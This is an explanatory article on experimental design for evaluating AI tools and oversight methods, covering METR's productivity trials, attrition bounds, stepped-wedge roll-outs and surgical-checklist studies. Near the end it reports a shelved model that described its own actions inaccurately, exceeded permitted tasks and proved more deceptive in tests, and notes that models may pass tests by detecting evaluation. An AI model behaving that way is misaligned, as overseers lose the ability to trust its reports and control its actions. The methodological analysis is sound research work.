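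In the first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and for nearly every task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The developers earned $150 an hour. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had forecast that they would take 24 per cent less time.

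Attrition in that study was small and almost even. Developers failed to finish seven tasks in the no-AI condition and six in the AI condition. Among developers who finished everything, AI still slowed work down by 21 per cent. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that the assignment had influenced this. They were less sure about recruitment, since people who relied heavily on AI might have stayed away. One developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

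The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. They again described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use, but the pay was now $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and called them an unreliable signal of how AI was affecting productivity.

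| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second study include zero, so neither estimate alone shows that AI made work faster. The returning developers are also a self-selected subset of the first group, so the change from +19 to −18 per cent is hard to interpret.

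Much of the loss of developers and tasks occurred before assignment. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep them. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

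There was also attrition in the strict sense, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. One developer finished none of those tasks.

### Which way the missing tasks push the result

METR argues that its estimates are probably too low. Developers chose not to take part, or withheld tasks, where they expected AI to help most. If they were right, the study misses the largest gains and underestimates the speed-up across all developers and tasks. The unfinished tasks would add to this error if they were the slow ones, because the no-AI average would then exclude their long hours.

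The argument depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help. In the first study, their forecasts were wrong on average, even about the direction of the effect. But developers who are too optimistic overall can still correctly rank tasks by how much time AI saves.

A blogger who signs as TFD checked this with the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), and estimated an overall speed-up of 6 per cent. The estimate was 12 per cent for tasks on which the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent for the others. This fits METR's argument but supports it only weakly. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not try to describe the uncertainty of the estimates. AI can also only save an hour on a fairly long task,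 so task length may explain some of the gap.

TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks a speed-up 7 points above the overall figure (the gap between 12 and 5 per cent), and the missing developers the speed-up of the fastest person in the sample, 25 per cent. Averaging the observed and assumed groups gave a speed-up of about 20 per cent. TFD described this method as a heuristic that leans towards high values. Still, plausible guesses about people who are not in the study can triple the estimate.

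METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but says that the pay cut probably contributed. Both changed between the first study and the second, so the data cannot separate their effects, which makes the studies harder to compare. The comparison is also harder because some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how long any one task had taken.

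METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable" and adds that the new data suggest a material acceleration from recent models. The evidence that the method is unreliable is much better than the evidence for acceleration. The acceleration claim relies heavily on the argument about selection and on interviews with developers, because the measured effects are compatible with no acceleration.

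### METR's redesigns

METR listed six ways forward, three of which keep or could keep random assignment. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Or it could randomise whole developers, so that each works either with or without AI for the whole study. This would remove much of the selection among tasks, but METR expects more developers to refuse, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

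The other three are records of how people use AI, questionnaires, and tests in which agents work alone. METR has tried the first two. In an exploratory analysis of its staff's transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven people worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with the coding agent Claude Code as they would have without it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so the sample leaves out work they thought it wouldn't help with.

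METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR warns of significant selection bias. METR's staff, who knew of the gap between perceived and measured gains in the first study, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Alternatives like this survey avoid asking anybody to work without AI, but their results still depend on who answers and which tasks are counted.

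Engineers' choices about which jobs to include in a trial of an oversight method could bias the result in either direction. Engineers who trust the reviewers may keep their most dangerous jobs out because the trial might leave those jobs unreviewed. The trial would then miss the jobs in which review prevents the most harm. Engineers who find reviews slow may keep out urgent work, where rushed instructions perhaps cause more violations and reviewers have less time to catch them. A developer needs to ask engineers which jobs they kept out, and why, before it calls its estimate conservative.

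### Worst-case bounds

If outcomes are missing after assignment, an analyst can calculate the range of effects compatible with the data. Suppose a company randomly selects 1,000 of 2,000 runs for review, and auditors later read the logs to see whether the agent broke a rule. When a run crashes, its log is lost unless somebody has saved it, and reviewers save many of these logs. The auditors therefore have logs for 900 reviewed runs, 45 with a violation, and for 720 unreviewed runs, 72 with a violation. The violation rates are 5 and 10 per cent, so the naive estimate of the effect of review is −5 percentage points.

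The missing runs could change this a great deal. To find the largest possible benefit, the analyst assumes that none of the 100 missing reviewed runs contained a violation and that all 280 missing unreviewed runs did:

45/1,000 − (72 + 280)/1,000 = 4.5% − 35.2% = −30.7 points

The opposite assumptions give the least favourable result:

(45 + 100)/1,000 − 72/1,000 = 14.5% − 7.2% = +7.3 points

Lee credits this kind of bound to Horowitz and Manski. It requires no assumption about why the logs are missing, but the range is so wide that the company can't tell whether reviews help or harm. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width is the sum of the two missing shares, here 10 + 28 = 38 points.

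### Lee's trimming bounds

Lee narrows the range by adding one assumption, monotonicity, which means that the assignment can affect in only one direction whether the outcome is missing. In the example, a review may save a log that would otherwise have been lost, but it never causes a log to be lost.

Under this assumption there are three kinds of run. In 72 per cent of runs the log survives with or without a review. In 18 per cent it survives only with a review, and in 10 per cent it never survives. The 720 unreviewed runs with logs all belong to the first kind. The 900 reviewed runs are a mixture of 720 of the first kind and 180 of the second, so the share to remove is

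(0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 0.20,

which is 180 runs. The analyst doesn't know which 180, and therefore tries both extremes. If they include all 45 violations, the remaining 720 have none and the effect is 0 − 10 = −10 points. If they include no violations, the remaining rate is 45/720 = 6.25 per cent and the effect is −3.75 points.

| Calculation | Effect of reviews, percentage points | Assumption about missing logs | Runs to which it applies |
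|---|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | −5 | Unrelated to violations in each group | All runs |
| Worst-case bounds | −30.7 to +7.3 | None | All runs |
| Lee's bounds | −10 to −3.75 | Reviews never cause a loss | Runs whose log survives either way |

Both of Lee's bounds are negative, so reviews reduce violations among the runs the bounds apply to. If the runs are independent, chance error adds nearly 3 points on either side of the −3.75, and the upper end of that range is still just below zero.

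The bounds apply only to runs whose logs survive with or without a review. They exclude the crash-prone runs, where agents may do the most damage. A company that wants to know the effect on all its runs has to return to the worst-case bounds or find the missing logs.

Monotonicity is also restrictive. It would fail if some engineers got tired of waiting for a reviewer and killed the run, because the review would then have caused the outcome to be missing. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable using only data on assignments, outcomes and missingness.

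He also describes a procedure by Zhang and Rubin that works without monotonicity if the observed shares of the two groups add up to more than 100 per cent. In the example, only 100 reviewed runs have no logs, so reviews could have caused at most 100 runs to lose them. At least 620 of the 720 unreviewed runs would therefore have kept their logs under review. Removing 100 runs from the unreviewed side and 280 from the reviewed side, in the most and least favourable ways, gives a range from about −11.6 to +7.3 points. Because this range includes zero, the firm conclusion that reviews help depends on monotonicity, and the company should check whether engineers killed runs while they waited for review.

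Lee developed the method to evaluate Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised study had shown that the programme raised participants' earnings, but not whether it raised their hourly wages, because people without a job have no wage to record. At week 90, wages were missing for about 54 per cent of participants, yet Lee's bounds on the effect were 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. The bounds were narrow because almost the same share of each group had a job. Their width depends on the difference between the groups in the share of missing wages, and hardly at all on the total missing. Worst-case bounds for week 208, by contrast, ran from roughly −75 to +80 per cent.

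### A workplace experiment with unequal losses

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, used Lee's bounds in an experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. The researchers work at Microsoft. All participants could use its assistant, Copilot, and only their instructions differed. In the first task, 194 pairs each wrote a plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs worked as they liked, and the other half had to discuss the plan in a video meeting and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. In the second task, each person worked alone after either standard training or a session that presented AI as a "thought partner".

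The second task came at the end of a full day, and many people left early or handed in nothing. The researchers had no document from 55.2 per cent of the treatment group and 36.6 per cent of the control group. A language model gave full marks to 77.0 per cent of the documents they had from the treatment group and 61.8 per cent of those from the control group. Judging only by these documents, the new training appears to have raised the share with full marks by 15 percentage points (p = 0.022).

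Lee's method shows that the gain is not robust to selective attrition. Groups of equal size produced 123 control documents and 87 treatment documents, so the analyst removes 36 control documents. If all 36 had full marks, the control group's share with full marks falls to 46 per cent and the effect is +31 percentage points. If none of them did, the share rises to 87 per cent and the effect is −10 points. Farach and colleagues accept that the result may come from selection alone. They also chose full marks as the outcome only after seeing how many documents reached the maximum. The average score, which they had specified in advance, did not differ significantly between the groups, and the bounds on the difference ran from −1.58 to +1.90 on a 20-point scale.

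The result of the first task held up after accounting for attrition. In that task, 26.8 per cent of treatment pairs failed to produce a plan, compared with 4.1 per cent of control pairs, and the plans from treatment pairs scored 4.96 points lower out of 22. Lee's bounds on the effect ran from −7.01 to −3.34, and the confidence intervals around both were entirely negative. Worst-case bounds, which don't assume monotonicity, are also below zero. They allow each missing plan any score from the minimum of 2 to the maximum of 22, and put the effect between about −7.5 and −1.4, though with chance error the upper bound could be above zero.

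The bounds deal only with missing documents. All the control pairs worked in the morning and all the treatment pairs in the afternoon, so a slow network or tired organisers after lunch could have lowered the treatment pairs' scores. Farach and colleagues calculate that fatigue would have to be about three times as strong as the largest daily-rhythm effect in the research literature to explain the whole gap, but their calculation does not cover the network. The language model also gave longer documents higher scores, and adjusting for length reduces the gap by a third.

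They also analysed failure to produce a plan as an outcome. This avoids missing data, because every pair either handed in a plan or did not. Four of the 97 control pairs and 26 of the 97 treatment pairs did not. A company that tests reviews can likewise analyse whether engineers cancel a run as an outcome. If reviews double the number of cancelled runs, that is a drawback of the method, whatever the violation rate in the runs that finish.

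### Models that are never released

Attrition affects whole models too. Developers may hold back a model that does badly in pre-release tests, so a comparison of released models leaves out those that failed. Suppose a company develops three models with 20, 40 and 60 violations per 1,000 runs and releases them all, for an average of 40. The company then adopts a new training method that has no effect, and a rule against releasing any model with a rate above 50. Its next three models have the same rates as the first three, but it holds back the one at 60, so the released models average 30. The method seems to have prevented 10 violations per 1,000 runs.

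The same rule can hide a real effect if it applies both before and after the change. Without the method, the models at 20 and 40 pass, with an average of 30, and the model at 60 fails. If the method lowers every rate by 10, all three models pass, with rates of 10, 30 and 50, and their average is also 30. A comparison of released models shows no improvement because the second average includes a model that passes only because of the method.

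OpenAI provided a public example in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, and that it sometimes described its own actions inaccurately and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

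OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Anyone tracking the Astra line's safety through its public releases therefore goes straight from version 6 to version 6.2. If they credited a training method with any improvement between the two, they would be leaving out the one model known to have got worse.

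That model may be the most informative of the three. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits, and that OpenAI plans to investigate why. A developer has the test results for such a model, so it can include the model in its own evaluations. Outside researchers know about this one because it made the news, which rarely happens, and they can't count the models that companies drop without an announcement.

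Choosing which models to release by their test results also makes the released models look better in the tests than they will be in use. Some pass because the sampled tasks happened to suit them, and others perhaps because they detected that they were being tested. To judge a training method, a developer should decide which models to include before it sees their scores, and compare all the models it trained with the method to all those it trained without it.

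### Preventing and repairing losses

A company needs a record of every unit from the moment of assignment, including runs that engineers cancelled, teams that the company later merged, and models that it shelved. It should also list the eligible units before the draw, so that it can compare the tasks that engineers submitted with those they held back. Existing records may not be enough. In the first METR study, about half the tasks did not appear as formal issues in the project's repository, so Becker and colleagues had to track them separately.

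It also matters when engineers learn a run's assignment. If they commit to the run first and learn the assignment only as it starts, those who object will mostly refuse before the draw, so their refusal limits the scope of the result without biasing the comparison. The commitment helps reduce attrition after the draw but doesn't guarantee completion. Developers in the first METR study had committed to finishing every task but left 13 undone.

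Outcomes should come from logs that software writes in the same way for both groups. In the example with 1,000 runs in each group, the problem arose because reviewers saved logs that nobody else did. If the system had copied each log to a separate server during the run, the company would have had nearly all 2,000. Automatic logging also continues after a team abandons the method, which matters because an analysis by assignment must include that team's outcomes.

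The company can follow up a random sample of the logs that are still missing. Suppose it restores 50 of the 100 missing reviewed logs and 70 of the 280 missing unreviewed ones from backups, at some expense, and auditors find violations in 10 and 14 of them respectively. Both rates are 20 per cent, which implies about 20 violations among all the missing reviewed runs and 56 among the missing unreviewed ones. The totals become 65 and 128 per 1,000 runs, and the estimated effect is −6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8. This estimate covers all the runs and does not assume monotonicity. It does require the sample to be random and nearly every log in it to be recoverable, because logs that are easy to recover may have a different violation rate from the rest.

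Better data collection cannot recover an outcome that never existed. Lee points out that it can recover the answers of people who skipped an interview, but not the wage of somebody who had no job. Similarly, a run that an engineer cancelled before the agent did anything has no violations to find, so the company can only count such runs in each group.

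## Randomising the order of a roll-out

Many of the developers METR recruited did not want to do half their work without AI. Engineers may object less to waiting a few weeks, and a company can use the waiting teams as a control group. In a delayed-start trial, the company randomly chooses which teams get the method now and which get it later. A stepped-wedge design extends this to several start dates. All the teams begin without the method, adopt it in random order, and then keep it. The name comes from a hepatitis study in the Gambia in the 1980s, whose schedule looked like a wedge with steps when drawn as a grid.

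### Twelve teams over five months

Suppose the invented company can train enough reviewers to start three more teams on the method each month, and draws lots to decide the order in which teams start. In the table, every group has the company's average rate, the same background fall of 2 a month and the same effect of 6 from the method. Figures in bold are for months with the method.

| Teams | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
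|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 40 | **32** | **30** | **28** | **26** |
| Second three | 40 | 38 | **30** | **28** | **26** |
| Third three | 40 | 38 | 36 | **28** | **26** |
| Last three | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | **26** |

The grid contains 30 team-months without the method and 30 with it. An analyst who pools them gets

without: (12 × 40 + 9 × 38 + 6 × 36 + 3 × 34) / 30 = 38

with: (3 × 32 + 6 × 30 + 9 × 28 + 12 × 26) / 30 = 28

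and concludes that the method prevents 10 violations per 1,000 runs. Four of the 10 are background trend. The team-months without the method fall on average in month 1 and those with it in month 3, and the rate drops by 4 in between. Drawing lots does not prevent this mistake, because any stepped-wedge schedule has most of its untreated months early and most of its treated months late.

Comparing teams within the same month removes the trend. The differences are 38 − 32, 36 − 30 and 34 − 28, which is 6 each time. Months 0 and 4 cannot be used this way, because within each month all the teams are in the same condition.

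### The Hussey and Hughes model

Real teams also differ from each other. If the draw puts two hard-task teams and one routine team in the first group, that group starts at an average of about 49 violations, against 37 for the other nine teams. In month 1, the first group's rate is 41 with the method and the waiting teams' rate is 35, so the method seems to add 6 violations. Comparing the changes since month 0 correctly shows that the method removes 6, because the first group's rate fell by 8 and the others' by 2.

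The standard model, which Hussey and Hughes published in 2007, makes both corrections at once:

Yᵢₜ = μ + αᵢ + βₜ + θXᵢₜ + error

Here Yᵢₜ is the rate of team i in month t, μ is an overall average, and Xᵢₜ is 1 if the team has started using the method by then and 0 otherwise. θ is the effect of the method. The team effect αᵢ accounts for anything that makes one team's rate permanently higher than another's, such as harder tasks. The month effect βₜ accounts for anything that changes every team's rate equally in a given month, such as the background trend or a new base model that all teams receive together. Hussey and Hughes treated the team effects as random draws from a common distribution. The calculations below give each team its own fixed effect, so they use only changes within teams.

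The model cannot remove the effect of a change that reaches only some teams. If the first three teams also get tighter permissions in month 1, θ will include the effect of those permissions.

If chance differences between runs are the only noise, the standard error of θ with 1,000 runs per team per month is about 3, compared with nearly 16 for the simple comparison of six teams with six others. Four times as many runs would halve it to about 1.5, because the model has removed the permanent differences between teams. Those differences remained in the simple comparison, so more runs hardly helped there. The standard error of θ would be larger if teams also had good and bad months of their own.

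### Permuting the order

Standard errors are unreliable with so few teams, but the analyst can use the random draw to test whether the method had an effect. If the method did nothing, each team would have had the same rates whatever its start date. The analyst can therefore keep the rates as they are, reassign the start dates in every other order that the draw could have produced, and estimate θ for each order. The p-value is the share of all orders, including the real one, whose estimate is at least as large in absolute value as the real order's estimate.

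In an example with no noise, four teams start one at a time in months 1 to 4, and the method has an effect of −6. The real order gives an estimate of −6. If the analyst recalculates it with the first two teams' start dates swapped, the estimate shrinks to −2.8, and if the whole order is reversed, it becomes +2. Of the 24 possible orders, only the real one gives an estimate as large as 6 in either direction, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Four teams cannot produce a lower p-value, however well the method works and however many runs they supply. Six teams starting one at a time would allow 720 orders and a p-value as low as 0.0014.

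Twelve teams in four groups of three allow

12! / (3! × 3! × 3! × 3!) = 369,600

orders, so the number of orders no longer limits the p-value in practice. A computer can work through them all or take a random sample of several thousand. The company can also draw lots separately among the routine and the hard-task teams, with one routine and two hard-task teams starting in months 1 and 3 and the reverse in months 2 and 4. That leaves 32,400 orders, and the analyst should use only those, because the draw could not have produced the others.

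### Teams that do not wait their turn

Waiting teams know that the method is coming, and some will start early. Suppose the last three teams copy the review script and start in month 2 instead of month 4. The figure for month 3 is then 28 in both groups, so the company sees no effect that month. Over the whole grid, an analysis by assigned start dates estimates an effect of 3.4 instead of 6.

The analyst could use the actual start dates instead, but teams that choose their own date may do so because they have just had a bad month, which would bring back regression to the mean. It is safer to use the assigned schedule as an instrument, as in an encouragement design. Fitting the same model with uptake as the outcome, instead of the violation rate, shows that the schedule changed uptake by only 0.57 times as much as the company intended. Dividing the schedule's estimated effect on the violation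 rate, 3.4, by 0.57 again gives 6.

Leakage is harder to detect because a waiting team's logs show no use of the method. Suppose early teams share their safer prompts, and every waiting team gets half the benefit from month 1 on. The month effects then absorb that shared half, and the estimate of θ is 3. Teams that share code should therefore start together, although this leaves fewer units to permute.

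Anticipation can exaggerate the estimated effect. Suppose engineers rush risky jobs through in the last month before the reviewers arrive, which raises their team's rate by 3 in that month. Each team's improvement is then measured from an inflated baseline, and teams about to start are a poor control group for the others. The estimate becomes 9. To reduce this bias, a company can tell each team its start date only shortly beforehand, or leave each team's last month before the start out of the analysis. Leaving it out discards much of the data in a five-month study.

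### Effects that grow with use

The model assumes that the method takes full effect in a team's first month and that the effect then stays constant. But reviewers get better with practice. In *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019) allow the effect to develop over several periods, and they warn that assuming too short a delay can bias the estimate. Assuming too long a delay only makes the estimate less precise.

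The bias can be severe. Let δ₁ be the reduction in a team's first month with the method, δ₂ the reduction in its second month, and so on. Fitted to the company's grid, the constant-effect model estimates the reduction as

1.0 × δ₁ + 0.3 × δ₂ − 0.1 × δ₃ − 0.2 × δ₄

The weights add up to 1, but the last two are negative. If the reduction grows month by month from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, the estimate is 2 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 1, which is smaller than the effect in any month. If the method does nothing for two months and then prevents 6 violations per 1,000 runs, the estimate is −1.8, so the method appears to increase violations.

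The negative weights arise because the model also compares teams that have just started using the method with teams that already have it. When the early teams keep improving, the model counts part of that improvement as background trend and subtracts it from every team's results.

The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month of use. In the company's grid, waiting teams provide a comparison for three groups in their first month of use, two in their second and only one in its third. No team is still waiting in month 4, so the estimate of the effect after four months depends entirely on the statistical model. A company that expects slow learning should leave more time between the first start and the last.

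### How many teams to start each month

Xiong and colleagues also worked out which schedule gives the most precise estimates. If the effect is immediate, the share of teams with the method should rise in equal steps, which over five months would be 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. With 12 teams, about one starts in the first month of measurement and about one is still waiting in the last. The company's grid, which goes from no teams to all of them, achieves 94 per cent of the best possible precision (the inverse of the variance), so the company has little reason to change it.

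When the effect develops over one further month, the grid is the best schedule by Xiong and colleagues' measure, the sum of the precisions of the separate monthly effect estimates. If the effect takes longer to develop, the best schedule is S-shaped, with few teams starting at the beginning, many in the middle and few at the end. For an effect that develops over two further months, about two, four, four and two teams would start on successive dates. Xiong and colleagues recommend following the same pattern within each type of unit, which here means applying it separately to routine and hard-task teams.

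These results assume that a team's chance errors in different months are unrelated, which would be false if a tool stayed broken for weeks. They also assume that a team's outcomes don't change in anticipation of the method, and that one team's use of it doesn't affect another team's outcomes.

Xiong and colleagues also propose an adaptive version. After each period, an algorithm checks whether the estimate is precise enough to stop and, if not, sets how many units should start next. Using a study's own results to decide when to stop can make its estimates misleading, so the algorithm splits the units into separate sets with different purposes. The final estimate of the effect still uses data from all of them. In simulations based on four real data sets, including flu rates and grocery spending, their designs cut the cost of experimenting by more than half compared with fixed schedules. A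 company with 12 teams has too few to split this way with much confidence.

### Delay is still withholding

The argument against control groups also applies to a stepped-wedge design, because teams go without the method while they wait, even though all of them eventually get it. In the company's grid, nine teams are still waiting in month 1, six in month 2 and three in month 3, for a total of 18 team-months. At 1,000 runs per team per month, starting every team at once would have prevented 108 violations.

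A shortage of reviewers may force some teams to wait, but it doesn't justify choosing those teams at random. The usual defence of randomising is that it adds nothing to the delay, since the company could not have started every team at once. But the order still affects how many violations the method prevents. Suppose it prevents 10 violations per 1,000 runs in hard-task teams and 2 in routine ones. Starting with the hard-task teams would leave 60 preventable violations during the roll-out, while a random order would leave an average of 108, or 48 more.

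The company can avoid most of this conflict by putting the hard-task teams first and drawing lots only within each type. That leaves 400 possible orders, which allows a p-value as low as 0.0025, but from month 2 on no hard-task teams are still waiting, so none can serve as a control group. If the company does not know which teams would benefit most, it has no such reason to prefer one order to another. If it could start all 12 teams at once but delays nine of them for the sake of the study, it is withholding the method and needs the same justification as any other trial.

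A gradual start is also safer, because the company can stop after three teams if the method turns out to raise the violation rate.

### A delayed start at 19 universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a delayed-start trial of teaching with AI in classes, which resemble teams. The trial covered 55 classes with 42 instructors and 7,200 enrolments over three semesters. Each instructor designed an AI tool for the class, such as a tutor or a simulated client, and chose the outcome measures before learning whether the class was in the treatment or control group. The researchers sorted classes by subject and level, then randomly assigned those of the same kind to treatment or control. Instructors in the treatment group introduced their tool at once, while those in the control group had to wait at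 least one teaching term. All of the control instructors introduced theirs the next time they taught.

The analysis resembles the Hussey and Hughes model, with an effect for each class and each semester. It estimates the effect of AI separately for the semester in which a class introduced it and for later semesters, so the effect can change over time. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the analysis of class averages (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 in the analysis of individual students. The class averages are the safer basis because they include everyone, whereas the individual data omit students in treated classes who did not consent. Li and colleagues found no detectable effect on engagement or satisfaction with the course. Few classes had reached a second or third semester with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about whether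 the gain lasts.

Two instructors in the treatment group did not comply. One could not get the AI's answers accurate enough in time, and the other did not tell the students enough about the tool. Li and colleagues left both classes out of their main analysis, so it did not compare the groups as assigned. They included both classes in two further analyses, which used the assigned start as an instrument, and found similar results.

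Other exclusions were larger, and only 44 of the experiment's 67 class-terms remained in the analysis of learning. The researchers excluded ten because students could have used AI in the exam. That rule is easy to defend, but they had not registered it in advance. They excluded six more because of major changes to the curriculum or the assessments. If introducing AI prompted some of those changes, those six exclusions depend on the treatment and can bias the result.

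Both groups attended the same workshops and video meetings and had the same technical support. This helps isolate the effect of using AI in class, which was the only difference between the groups. But control instructors spent a term learning about a tool they could not yet use. They may have improved their teaching during that term, which would make the measured effect too small, or saved their best ideas for the following term, which would make it too large.

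No AI developer appears to have published a randomised roll-out of a safety method across its teams. The closest example is an electronics manufacturer's randomised roll-out of Copilot, studied by Cui and colleagues, but it measured developers' output rather than safety. The roll-out took only about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers who had Copilot with those still waiting for it. This helps to explain why the estimate was so imprecise. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (Alenezi, 2026) recommends randomised or staged deployment for evaluating automation in software teams, but it presents only a plan for such studies, without results.

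### The surgical safety checklist under three designs

Hospitals have used this kind of evaluation for longer. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist that surgical teams go through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the surgeon leaves the room. Like the review of an agent's actions, the checklist interrupts skilled work to catch mistakes, and staff can complete it without paying attention.

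| Study | Design | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries, 2009 | Before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Before and after, whole province | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Norway, two hospitals | Stepped wedge | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The 2009 study had no control group, but its results were so striking that Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks. Ontario required hospitals to publicly report their use of checklists from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 procedures performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. The confidence intervals include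 reductions of up to a fifth in the odds of death and a tenth in the odds of a complication, so they rule out improvements as large as those in the 2009 study.

Ontario's study, though large, is also a before-and-after comparison, so a background trend could have hidden a benefit. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, but Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, did not believe such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If he was right, the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist, which may be much smaller than the effect of using one.

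*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a trial in which Norwegian researchers randomised the order of adoption. In 2009 they drew lots among five surgical specialties in two hospitals and introduced the checklist in one specialty after another, three to four weeks apart. They argued that withholding the checklist would be unethical when it probably did more good than harm, and that surgeons who used it for some patients would find it hard not to carry its habits over to others. To limit this carry-over, they did not include the same specialty in both hospitals.

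The complication rate fell from 19.9 per cent in 2,212 operations without the checklist to 12.4 per cent in the 3,083 operations after its introduction, including those where staff did not use it. Staff completed all three parts of the checklist in 73.4 per cent of those 3,083 operations. The rate in that group was 11.5 per cent, which implies a rate of about 15 per cent in the other 820. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and the figures for deaths cover only patients whose surgical team completed the checklist.

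These percentages pool all the months, which is the mistake that made an effect of 6 look like 10 in the company's grid. The pooled groups also had different mixes of operations, with orthopaedic surgery making up 33 per cent of those without the checklist and 55 per cent of those with all three parts completed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, criticised the trial for this imbalance and for excluding operations in which staff had not complied. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Haugen and colleagues also reported complications for all 3,083 operations.

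The imbalance probably explains little of the fall. Cardiothoracic surgery, which had by far the most complications, kept nearly the same share of operations. After adjusting for specialty, the patient's health and a time trend, Haugen and colleagues estimated that the odds of a complication were 2.01 times as high without the checklist (95 per cent confidence interval 1.40 to 2.88), close to the unadjusted 1.91. But their model includes checklist operations only if staff used the checklist in full. If staff skipped it mainly in difficult or hurried cases, the comparison overstates the checklist's benefit.

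The reported p-value, below 0.001, is also too small, because the analysis treats thousands of operations as independent when only five specialties were randomised. Five specialties can be ordered in 120 ways, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below about 0.008. All three specialties at the first hospital came before both at the second, which would happen one time in ten if the order of all five were drawn without restriction. Differences between the hospitals therefore overlap with differences between early and late months.

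Comparing Norway with Ontario cannot show which design is more accurate, because the hospitals, patients and staff uptake of the checklist all differed. The Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence that the checklist prevented complications where staff used it fully. Ontario's result is better evidence of the effect a hospital system can expect from a mandate. An AI developer that makes reviews compulsory should expect an effect between the two.

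A later study in Scotland added a comparison group that was not randomly assigned. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that Ramsay and colleagues (2019) examined hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and found that deaths among surgical patients were 36.6 per cent lower after hospitals introduced the checklist. Patients who had no surgery showed no such improvement over the same years, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the programme's other measures for surgical patients.

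## Comparison groups that were not randomised

In Scotland, Ramsay and colleagues compared surgical patients with patients who had no surgery. An AI developer can make a similar comparison if some teams adopted a method and others did not. The developer then needs an assumption about what would have happened to the adopters without the method. Difference-in-differences assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount. Synthetic control combines several non-adopters into a closer match for a single adopter. Regression discontinuity needs a rule that applies the method above a threshold, and compares cases just above it with those just below.

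### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose the six careful teams in the invented company adopt the method after month 0, and the other six have not enrolled by month 5.

| Violation rate | Month 0 | Month 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six adopters | 34 | 18 | −16 |
| Six teams not yet enrolled | 46 | 36 | −10 |
| Difference | −12 | −18 | −6 |

Comparing the two groups in month 5 gives a reduction of 18, but 12 of that was there before the method started. Comparing the adopters with their own past gives a reduction of 16, but 10 of that is background trend. Subtracting the other group's change from the adopters' change, 16 − 10 = 6, removes both errors.

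The missing number is the rate the adopters would have had in month 5 without the method. The parallel-trends assumption supplies it:

E[Y₅(0) − Y₀(0) | D=1] = E[Y₅(0) − Y₀(0) | D=0]

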